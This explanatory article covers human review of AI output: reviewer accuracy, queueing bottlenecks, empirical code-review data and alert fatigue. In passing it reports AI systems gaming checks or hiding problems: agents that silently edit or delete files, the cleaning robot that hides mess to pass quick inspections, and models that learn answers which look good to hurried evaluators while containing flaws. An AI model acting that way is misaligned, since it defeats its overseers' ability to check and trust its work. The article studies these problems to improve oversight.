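# Tools for human review of AI output: avoiding bottlenecks and rubber-stamping

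## What human review of AI output is, and when checking costs less than redoing

In human review of AI output, a person called the reviewer must check what an AI system has produced or is about to do, and can approve, correct or reject it. Radiologists do this when they read a scan that software has already marked, programmers when they read code that a language model wrote, and office workers when they decide whether an AI assistant may send an email. A review tool is software that helps the reviewer check the AI system's work without repeating it, because a check that takes as long as the work itself saves no time.

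### The reviewer's job

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. Review is the part of oversight that deals with particular outputs and actions. A reviewer may approve, reject or correct an output, halt a process, flag a case or pass the decision to someone more senior.

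The output that people review has changed as AI has changed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts from older systems that gave a single prediction or risk score, which a person could judge as right or wrong. Language models produce long texts and programs that often have no single correct answer. AI agents, which carry out many steps with tools such as file editors and web browsers, also produce a trace, which records the agent's plan, steps, tool calls and stated reasons. The person who reads the trace is usually also the user who wanted the task done, so the same person has to pursue the goal and check how the agent pursues it.

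Reviewing AI output takes more than looking at it. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information reaches the reviewer, and whether the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. They then ask whether the reviewer has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether intervening is feasible in the time available. Their running example is software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who sees the software's probability score but cannot open the scan lacks information, and one who is not allowed to change the report lacks authority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes two usual choices of reviewer: subject experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, and oversight specialists trained in how AI systems fail.

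If any of these conditions is missing, review easily turns into rubber-stamping, which is approval without a check that could have changed the decision. Two causes are automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval. The result is over-reliance, which means accepting AI output or advice that is wrong.

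Timing determines what a reviewer can still prevent. When an agent waits for approval before acting, for instance to delete a folder or make a payment, the reviewer can prevent the harm entirely, but sees a proposal rather than a result and often has seconds to decide. Review of a finished product allows more care. Programmers do this with pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues examine before merging. With agents, however, a correct-looking result may hide what happened along the way. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent may have silently edited or deleted other files. A later audit examines work already in use, usually through a sample or statistics. It comes too late for the individual case, but it can change the system. In the scan example, a clinical safety officer who sees a pattern of errors can bring it to a committee that restricts the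 software to certain patients.

### Catch rate, false alarms and base rate

The base rate is the share of items that contain an error. The catch rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer, human or machine, detects. A false alarm is a correct item that the reviewer flags or rejects. In the invented example below, 50 of 1,000 items contain an error, a base rate of 5%. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct items.

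| | Item contains an error | Item is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Reviewer approves | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 rejections, about 30%, caught a real error. If the base rate of errors fell to 1% and the reviewer's skill stayed the same, only 8 of 107 rejections would catch one, or roughly one in thirteen. A person who learns from experience that most alarms are false has some reason to stop looking closely.

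Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The reviewer in the table decides correctly on 895 of the 1,000 items, or 89.5%, while someone who approved them all without reading them would score 95%. Their catch rates are 80% and zero. But the catch rate has to be read together with the false alarms, since a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act. A lower threshold brings more catches and more false alarms.

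Measuring a catch rate requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers usually plant known errors, called seeded errors, and test whether reviewers notice them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. In two of the six tasks, the agent delivered code that passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants repaired the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

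Beginners repaired 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven members. Repair rates also varied by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A catch rate therefore depends on both the reviewer and the kind of error. Successful participants spent 10.8 minutes on a task, while those who missed the defect spent 5.8, but part of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the figures do not show how long a careful check takes.

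### Why checking can be cheaper than producing

Finding a factor of 8,051 by trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes twenty-three attempts, the last being 83. If someone claims that 8,051 = 83 × 97, one multiplication is enough to confirm it. The gap widens quickly for longer numbers, because the work of trial division grows far faster with the number of digits than the work of multiplication.

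Computer scientists have a name, NP, for the class of yes-or-no problems in which a short piece of evidence lets one confirm a "yes" quickly. Most of them believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, carry the analogy over to AI: a person with limited powers can supervise a more capable model if the model finds the solution and the person merely verifies it. Their everyday example is a software bug. Finding one may require hours with the code, whereas a person who has been told the line and the input that triggers the failure can run it and see. (The same researchers, at OpenAI, also measured how well models judge answers compared with how well they write them, with mixed results.)

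How much time review saves depends on how often the reviewer rejects an item. Let *p* be the time a person needs to produce an item, *v* the time to check one, and *r* the share of items that the reviewer rejects and then redoes by hand. Review takes an average of *v* + *rp* per item, so it saves time only if *v* is less than (1 − *r*)*p*. If each item in the table takes an hour to produce and ten minutes to check, and 13.5% are rejected, the average is about 18 minutes. False alarms account for 95 of the 135 hours of rework. This calculation leaves out the harm done by the ten errors that the reviewer missed, which in medicine could outweigh the time saved.

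Preparation can lower *v*. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that an answer key makes a competition mathematics answer trivial to check, and that a good set of test cases saves a programmer much tedious reading. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, so the preparation is worthwhile when they can be used to check many items.

### Where the advantage disappears

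In the cases where checking takes less work than redoing, the reviewer receives a specific claim together with the means of confirming it. Without those means, checking can take more work than redoing. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product will find it very hard to establish that it has exactly two prime factors. Wei notes that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum, that following another person's data-processing script can take as long as writing one's own, and that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay.

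Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing on the page marks them. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a model summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom with an unusually active king. The summary reads well, but it leaves out that the king is a character in the video game Minecraft, which a reviewer would learn only by reading to the story's last words. It is hard to judge whether any text represents its sources fairly for the same reason. To decide that a literature review has overlooked no important study, a reviewer must know the literature, and by then has done much of the author's work.

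Wrong assumptions, by contrast, can survive checking because the reviewer never questions them. An analyst can confirm every formula in a financial model without asking whether the sales figures came from the right country. The checks may also be based on the same wrong assumption, as in the programming experiment, where automatic checks tested the basic functions and passed code that violated the brief.

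Confirming an error is also logically different from confirming that no errors exist. One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but proving the program correct means showing that it works for every possible input. A reviewer who has found nothing after an hour has learned only that any errors take more than an hour to find.

Reviewers can send back work that is hard to check, such as a tangled program, and ask for a simpler version, as editors and managers do with people. This works as long as work that looks obviously right generally is right. Saunders and colleagues worry about this condition, since a model trained to win human approval may learn to produce answers that look good to a hurried evaluator but contain systematic flaws. How often the condition holds has to be measured, and it probably differs between a spreadsheet and a security-critical program.

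### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Doubts about how well people check machines are older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Its argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not automate, which are to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

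Taking over a process requires practised skill and a current picture of its state, and people lose both when they no longer control it by hand. Monitoring requires sustained attention, but Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could stay attentive for no more than about half an hour when little was happening. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure attention, since they can copy down readings without taking them in.

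Bainbridge's more serious objection is that the operator may not be competent to check the computer. The plant installed the computer because it controls the process better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether it is doing so properly. If the computer weighs more variables than any person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". If human judgement was inadequate for controlling the process, it is also unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree. She described the general paradox that automation gives the operator a job that only a person still in control of the process could do.

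The argument applies to some kinds of AI review more than others. A reviewer with a finished report can take their time, and Bainbridge concluded that people free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A user who approves an agent's steps as it works is much more like her plant operator, and Mitchell and colleagues extend her argument to that case, though they describe the evidence as still emerging. One of her remedies also applies to AI review. She wrote that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient.

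### Scalable oversight

Training AI systems raises a related problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced "scalable oversight", the problem of getting good behaviour from a system with a limited number of careful human evaluations. Its example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot's designers would like to reward it according to how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. They don't have time to do that for every training example, so they rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can pass by hiding the mess. One proposal was to let the system see its true reward on a small fraction of occasions and learn which quick checks predict it.

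The same paper considered having a human approve risky actions in advance, but noted that there may be too many actions for a person to check, or they may come too fast. The system would also have to identify risky actions well and have something safe to do while it waited for approval.

Later work focused less on the expense of human evaluation and more on whether people are able to do it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) covers both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people must evaluate, such as book summaries and intricate code. More money or staff helps with the first problem but may do little for the second. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations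 of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people can judge hard examples badly even with perfect information and extra time.

In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult questions than the assistant alone or the same people unaided. But AI help does not remove the limit on how much people can review. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), human oversight will probably remain too expensive for every action of a very powerful model. The paper describes the growing practice of handing most oversight to cheaper AI judges, which are less accurate and are typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

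### Where a tool can save effort

Software can triage items, deciding which go to a person and which a machine accepts or checks. If it sent the reviewer 200 of the 1,000 items in the table, and those 200 contained 45 of the 50 errors, the base rate of errors among the reviewed items would rise from 5% to 22.5%, but no person would see the other five errors. A tool can also change what the reviewer sees for each item, for example by placing the source passage beside each claim or by arranging a long trace so that the risky steps stand out.

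A machine can also check the item first. Tests and proof checkers settle some questions without a person. A critic is an AI model that points out possible errors in another model's output. The reviewer still makes the decision, but checking the critic's specific complaints replaces part of the harder job of searching for errors. Finally, a tool can track the reviewer's performance. Ordinary records are of little use for this, because an approval looks the same whether the item was faulty or sound. Adding known errors to the items, called seeding, lets the tool measure how many the reviewer catches.

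## How review becomes the bottleneck

AI tools have made many kinds of output much faster to produce, but people check it at about the same speed as before, so unchecked work collects in a queue. Queueing theory shows that delays grow long well before reviewers are fully busy.

### Waiting time near the limit of capacity

Let λ be the average number of items that arrive per hour, and μ the average number a reviewer can check per hour. In the simplest model, items arrive at random and one reviewer checks them in order of arrival. The time per check follows an exponential distribution, so many checks are short and a few are long.

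A new item finds *L* others in the system on average, counting the one under review. Each takes 1/μ hours on average, and so does the new item, so its mean time in the system is *W* = (*L* + 1)/μ. During those *W* hours another λ*W* items arrive, and in a stable queue that number equals *L*. Replacing *L* with λ*W* gives *W* = 1/(μ − λ). For a reviewer who can check six items an hour, the results are:

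| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time in the system | Mean number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 19 |
| 6 or more | 100% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

Increasing arrivals from 5 an hour to 5.7 adds 14% to the work but more than triples the delay. At 4 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is idle for a third of the day. This slack lets the reviewer catch up after a busy spell, though it may look wasteful to a manager. At 7 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by about eight items in an eight-hour day and won't shrink until arrivals fall or capacity rises.

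In practice, an agent that finishes ten tasks overnight delivers them all at once, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. Several reviewers sharing a queue shorten the waits, but there is still a limit to how much they can review together.

The model also assumes that reviewers check every item at the same speed however long the queue is, but people under pressure do not. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of outputs multiplied by the time each needs for a proper review must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If 100 reports a week need half an hour each and the reviewers have only 40 hours, either 20 reports go unread or each gets 24 minutes instead of 30.

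*Queue & AI* (2026) models how a reviewer might choose which AI drafts to check. An experienced reviewer can often judge a draft's risk from a quick look, and every minute reviewing it delays the tasks behind it. In the model, the reviewer checks only drafts whose risk is above a threshold. The threshold rises with congestion, and falls when missed errors do more harm or when review is better at finding them. This result is theoretical and assumes a sensible reviewer who doesn't get tired. It implies that a short queue is poor evidence of sufficient capacity, since reviewers can keep a queue short by checking less.

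### The ceiling on speed-up

If a program change takes three hours to write and one to review, and AI made the writing instant, the change would still take an hour, so the process could become at most four times as fast. In general, if review takes a share *f* of the total time and AI makes everything else *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times as fast. When *f* is one quarter, doubling the writing speed makes the process 1.6 times as fast, and writing ten times as fast makes it about 3.1 times as fast. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law.

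The maximum speedup is smaller if AI output takes longer to check. If the review in this example took two hours instead of one, even instant writing would only halve the total time. The calculation also covers only one change and assumes a reviewer is ready for it. When reviewers are already fully occupied, faster writing lengthens the queue without producing more finished work.

Two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, found something close to this in data from many firms. According to *AI agents are great at writing new code*, a TechRadar article on their paper, AI increased the amount of code by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%, but they found no statistically significant increase in completed software. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, even though the proportion of employees doing reviews rose by 14%. The economists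 have since updated the paper, so these figures may have changed. According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), the update uses data on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

### One company's attempt to double its output

The most detailed account of what happens to review is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests and the tool records of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company set no limit on spending for AI coding tools.

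Because developers adopted the tools in different months, the researchers could compare the change in each person's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, controls for trends that affect everyone, such as a busy season. But developers chose when to start using AI, so the design cannot rule out that they changed their working habits in the same month.

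The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate links AI use to a rise of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the 5% level. Whatever the cause, each reviewer had about twice as much to review, because the company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times.

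The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues also separated reviews in which a person wrote a comment from approvals without one. Commented reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at around half. Because the volume had tripled, those percentages correspond to very different amounts of work. For every 100 pull requests at the start, they imply roughly the following numbers:

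| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, although an AI reviewer examined many of them. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found no problems, so these figures do not show how many of the added approvals were rubber-stamped.

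These review figures are company-wide trends without a comparison group, unlike the estimates of individual output. To measure review speed, the researchers compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-created with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-created ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They also received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so the researchers think reviewers engaged more with them, not that authors had more to redo. The AI-created pull requests may also have been harder in ways that the adjustment for size missed.

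The company's queue slowed much as the arithmetic would suggest. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with commented reviews took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, the same measure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because a growing share bypassed careful human review. The overall figure alone would therefore give the false impression that the bottleneck had cleared.

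### What the flat revert rate can show

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly across the company. One would expect that share to rise if the lost reviews had been catching serious defects. After adjusting for how busy authors were, the researchers also found that authors were no more likely to follow an AI-created pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same code repository. The differences were 0.3 percentage points within seven days and 0.6 within fourteen, both well within the range of chance.

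This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the company may have chosen the right changes to exempt.

But a revert rate is a coarse measure of what review contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one change in 200 would have been reverted if human review hadn't stopped it. Removing that review from 21% of pull requests would raise the revert rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Other changes at the company could easily hide an increase that small. A revert also requires someone to notice the defect and decide to undo the change rather than repair it, and developers may prefer to repair it when AI makes that easy.

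One reason for caution is that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the fixes were for old defects or new ones in AI-written code. Their test for follow-up fixes would also miss repairs by a colleague and faults that took more than two weeks to appear. They acknowledge that their measures leave out incidents and how hard the code will be to maintain. The flat revert rate therefore makes an immediate disaster unlikely, but provides little evidence about slower or rarer harm.

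### Review rates across many projects

This company's unlimited AI budget and public target were unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors test whether developers understand their own work. The paper uses public GitHub records from a much wider group, 224 organisations that develop AI software, to compare early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. It counts a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

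For pull requests without detectable AI use, the rate held at around 80%. For those with AI use it was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. These figures pool all the pull requests and give each the same weight, so the projects that merge the most dominate the result. When the researchers instead averaged the rates of individual projects, weighted by the number of core contributors, the gap disappeared. In June 2026 the pooled rates were 78.8% without detectable AI use and 71.2% with it, while the weighted averages were 78.2% and 78.1%.

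The pooled rate better shows how much AI-written code enters these projects without review, while the weighted rate better shows what happens in projects where most of the developers work. The difference between them suggests that the missing reviews are concentrated in projects that merge many AI-written changes per developer, where reviewers are likely to be scarce.

Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. But in projects active throughout that period, people reviewed 44% in June 2026, so part of the fall reflects new projects entering the data. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume alone and did not establish how much AI they used.

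Human reviewers also commented less. They left about four comments per thousand lines of code in early 2024. By June 2026, they left 1.8 per thousand lines on changes without detected AI use and 1.4 on those with it. Part of the drop is due to larger changes. The monthly figures for changes without detected AI use imply that the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to 600 between early 2024 and spring 2026, while the comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.13. The line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would read closely. The group without detected AI use probably also includes some AI-written code, because some AI use left no trace.

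### Who counts as a reviewer

Results from other public projects look contradictory because researchers counted different things. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% and visible human participation in only 16%. These results look far worse than the company's 68%, but the study treated every pull request without comments as unreviewed, including any that a person had silently approved. Counted in a similar way, human review at the company would have fallen from about 39% to 21%.

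In projects with pull requests from both people and AI agents, Duma and colleagues found that people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones, but in different ways. Among the reviewed pull requests, people alone had reviewed 25% of the human-written ones but only 8% of the agents'. About 26% of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human work. A person who gives such an instruction may have read the code carefully or may only be passing on an error message.

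Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report the opposite trend to the company's. In their sample of public projects, over half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written ones. Developers who had at first merged agents' work unchecked seem to have become more careful.

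However, the person who started the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work receives more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that person counts as a reviewer or as the author. Either is defensible, because someone who gave an agent a one-line request and then read all its code has done real checking, but may share any misunderstanding in the request.

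Review speed is also hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues found that public projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish trade press article on data from the software vendor LinearB, reports that agents' changes wait more than five times as long for review as other changes. The article attributes this partly to nobody in particular feeling responsible for some changes. A change may merge quickly because it was simple or because nobody looked at it, and it may wait a long time only because nobody wanted it.

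### The reviewers' workload

Review work grows faster than the number of items when each item is also larger. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, changes per developer rose 51% in a year and lines per change rose 106%. Each developer therefore produces roughly three times as much code, and the share of changes reviewed within a day has been declining. Houck also cites research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing code, so asking them to review more has limits.

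AI-written code can also take longer to understand. Agarwal and colleagues collected blog and forum posts in which practitioners describe having to reconstruct why the code is the way it is, because no human author can explain the decisions behind it. So reviewers get through fewer items each hour while more arrive.

Open-source projects have particular trouble limiting submissions because anyone can propose a change. TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time*, an article on a Linux Foundation study, reports that a quarter of pull requests are described as low-quality "AI slop". Only 61% of respondents said they reviewed code in detail before submitting it. When contributors skip that step, they leave the work to a maintainer who knows less about what they were trying to do.

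Pull-request records also leave out the checking people do while an agent is still working. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. They presumably spend part of that time reading plans, answering the agent's questions and inspecting unfinished work.

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) provides evidence from a source with less obvious reason to favour such products. It draws on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up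 with the volume of pull requests.

People with the most to review may be the most likely to try AI review, so that correlation does not show that it is useless. But the correlation gives little support to the idea that adding an AI reviewer solves the problem by itself. The developers in Murphy-Hill's study rated other measures most useful: giving review more time and resources, making authors do more of the checking before they submit, and directing reviewers to the issues that matter most.

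There are far fewer measurements outside software. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang, draws on an industry panel and conversations with organisations in New Zealand. It describes employees who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, sometimes on subjects they know little about, and send it to an expert for a "sanity check". The expert may need hours to correct and rewrite it. Tate and Yang estimate that the writer of such a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these proportions have now reversed.

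An organisation can save time overall and still overload its expert reviewers. Suppose a report once took eight hours to write and two to review. If it now takes half an hour to generate and four hours to review, the total time has fallen by more than half, but the reviewer's hours have doubled. If the organisation uses the saved time to commission twice as many reports, the reviewer will need four times as many hours as before.

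Tate and Yang say that some reviewers respond by letting things through, and others burn out and leave. Their employers may replace them with more junior staff, who are more willing to trust AI-generated text and sign it off quickly. The queue then moves faster, but fewer people in the organisation could recognise an error.

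## How overloaded reviewers start approving without checking

When a reviewer starts letting more errors through, usually either they have become worse at telling faulty items from correct ones, or they notice as much as before but want stronger evidence before rejecting an item. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately.

### Discrimination and willingness to reject

Suppose that every item leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. For correct items, suspicion varies around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For faulty items it varies in the same way around a higher average, called *d′* ("d prime"). The larger *d′* is, the better the reviewer discriminates. The reviewer rejects an item when suspicion exceeds a threshold *t*, so that

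catch rate = Φ(*d′* − *t*)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of correct items has a *d′* of 2.56 and a threshold of 1.28. Either kind of change can bring the catch rate down to 50%:

| Reviewer | *d′* | *t* | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
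| At the start | 2.56 | 1.28 | 90% | 10% |
| More reluctant to reject | 2.56 | 2.56 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Worse at discriminating | 1.28 | 1.28 | 50% | 10% |

The reluctant reviewer notices as much as before but now rejects an item only if it looks at least as bad as the average faulty one. The reviewer in the last row keeps the original threshold for rejection but reads so hastily that faulty items look only half as suspicious. Their catch rates are identical, so their results differ only in the rate of false alarms.

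Reviewers who are reluctant to flag items can look more accurate overall. Among 1,000 items with 50 errors, this reluctance cuts wrong decisions from 100 to 30 but raises missed errors from 5 to 25.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this effect in breast cancer screening. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 added mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

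The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. The signs were therefore visible to an expert who expected to find cancer.

False alarms were rarer in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, but chance could explain the difference. If the radiologists had changed only their threshold, the clinic's rate would have been closer to 10% by the formulas above. They may therefore also have been worse at telling healthy cases from diseased ones in the clinic, though 50 healthy cases allow only a rough estimate.

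The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should have tried harder with apparently real patients, but interruptions on a working day could still have had some effect. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by changing only how often the target appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did.

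Most of the laboratory evidence suggests that reluctance is the cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one were higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, while the change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets was too small to distinguish from zero. The true shift in thresholds may be smaller, because the researchers could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, and because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

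Thresholds for reporting a target rose further in experiments that told participants after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that an image contained no target. A programmer who approves a command and sees nothing break presumably also learns to expect no problems, and some damage stays hidden.

A higher threshold is a sensible response to rare errors if every mistake costs the same. In the model above, the threshold that minimises the total cost of mistakes is

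*t* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − *p*)*F* / (*pM*)]

where *p* is the base rate, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed error. With equal costs and a *d′* of 2.56, the best threshold is 1.28 when half the items are faulty. At a base rate of 1% it rises to 3.07, and a reviewer who adopts it catches only 30% of the errors. But if a missed error costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1.28 again. Evans and colleagues say much the same in words. It is usually wise to doubt that one has seen something very rare, but this habit may serve people badly in cancer screening.

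### Wandering attention

In the older vigilance experiments that Bainbridge drew on, people watched for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with the work of radiologists and airport screeners, who examine images that stay on the screen until they choose to move on. A reviewer watching an agent's actions scroll past can miss an error through a moment's inattention, but a pull request or a permission prompt stays until the reviewer responds.

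Attention can still lapse when an image stays in place. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* hypothesizes that people disengage more often when there is seldom anything to find, and miss targets while their minds wander. They may also stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

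This makes a raised threshold harder to interpret. A person who examines only half of an image will find fewer targets and mistake fewer harmless objects for targets. Both rates also fall when someone examines the whole image but becomes reluctant to reject. The laboratory results therefore do not show that reviewers saw the rare errors and decided to let them pass. They may have stopped looking too early, as a reviewer does who stops reading a long report on page ten and misses an error on page twelve.

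### Repeated prompts

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Doctors dealt with repeated prompts long before coding agents existed, because their record-keeping and prescribing software interrupts them with warnings and reminders. They usually call the result alert fatigue. In the survey *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of physicians found the alerts helpful, yet 55% admitted to dismissing some without reading them.

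*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. Their software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

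Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for those who received fewer. After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. About a quarter of the reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats was associated with a further 10% drop in acceptance.

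The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. This suggests that prompts with little new information do more harm than a full schedule, but yearly totals are a poor measure of how rushed someone is during a visit. Because the study compared different clinicians, those who received many reminders may also have differed in ways the records did not capture.

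If exposure alone made people less responsive, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall. Ancker and colleagues found this pattern in only one of six new reminders, a flu vaccine reminder that had probably become less relevant as the season went on. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) did find a decline among 178 physicians who received alerts about patients suitable for a clinical trial. Their response rate started at about 50% and fell by 2.7% every two weeks, as Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reported, but it was still between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks. People thus seem to habituate to a single useful alert, but slowly.

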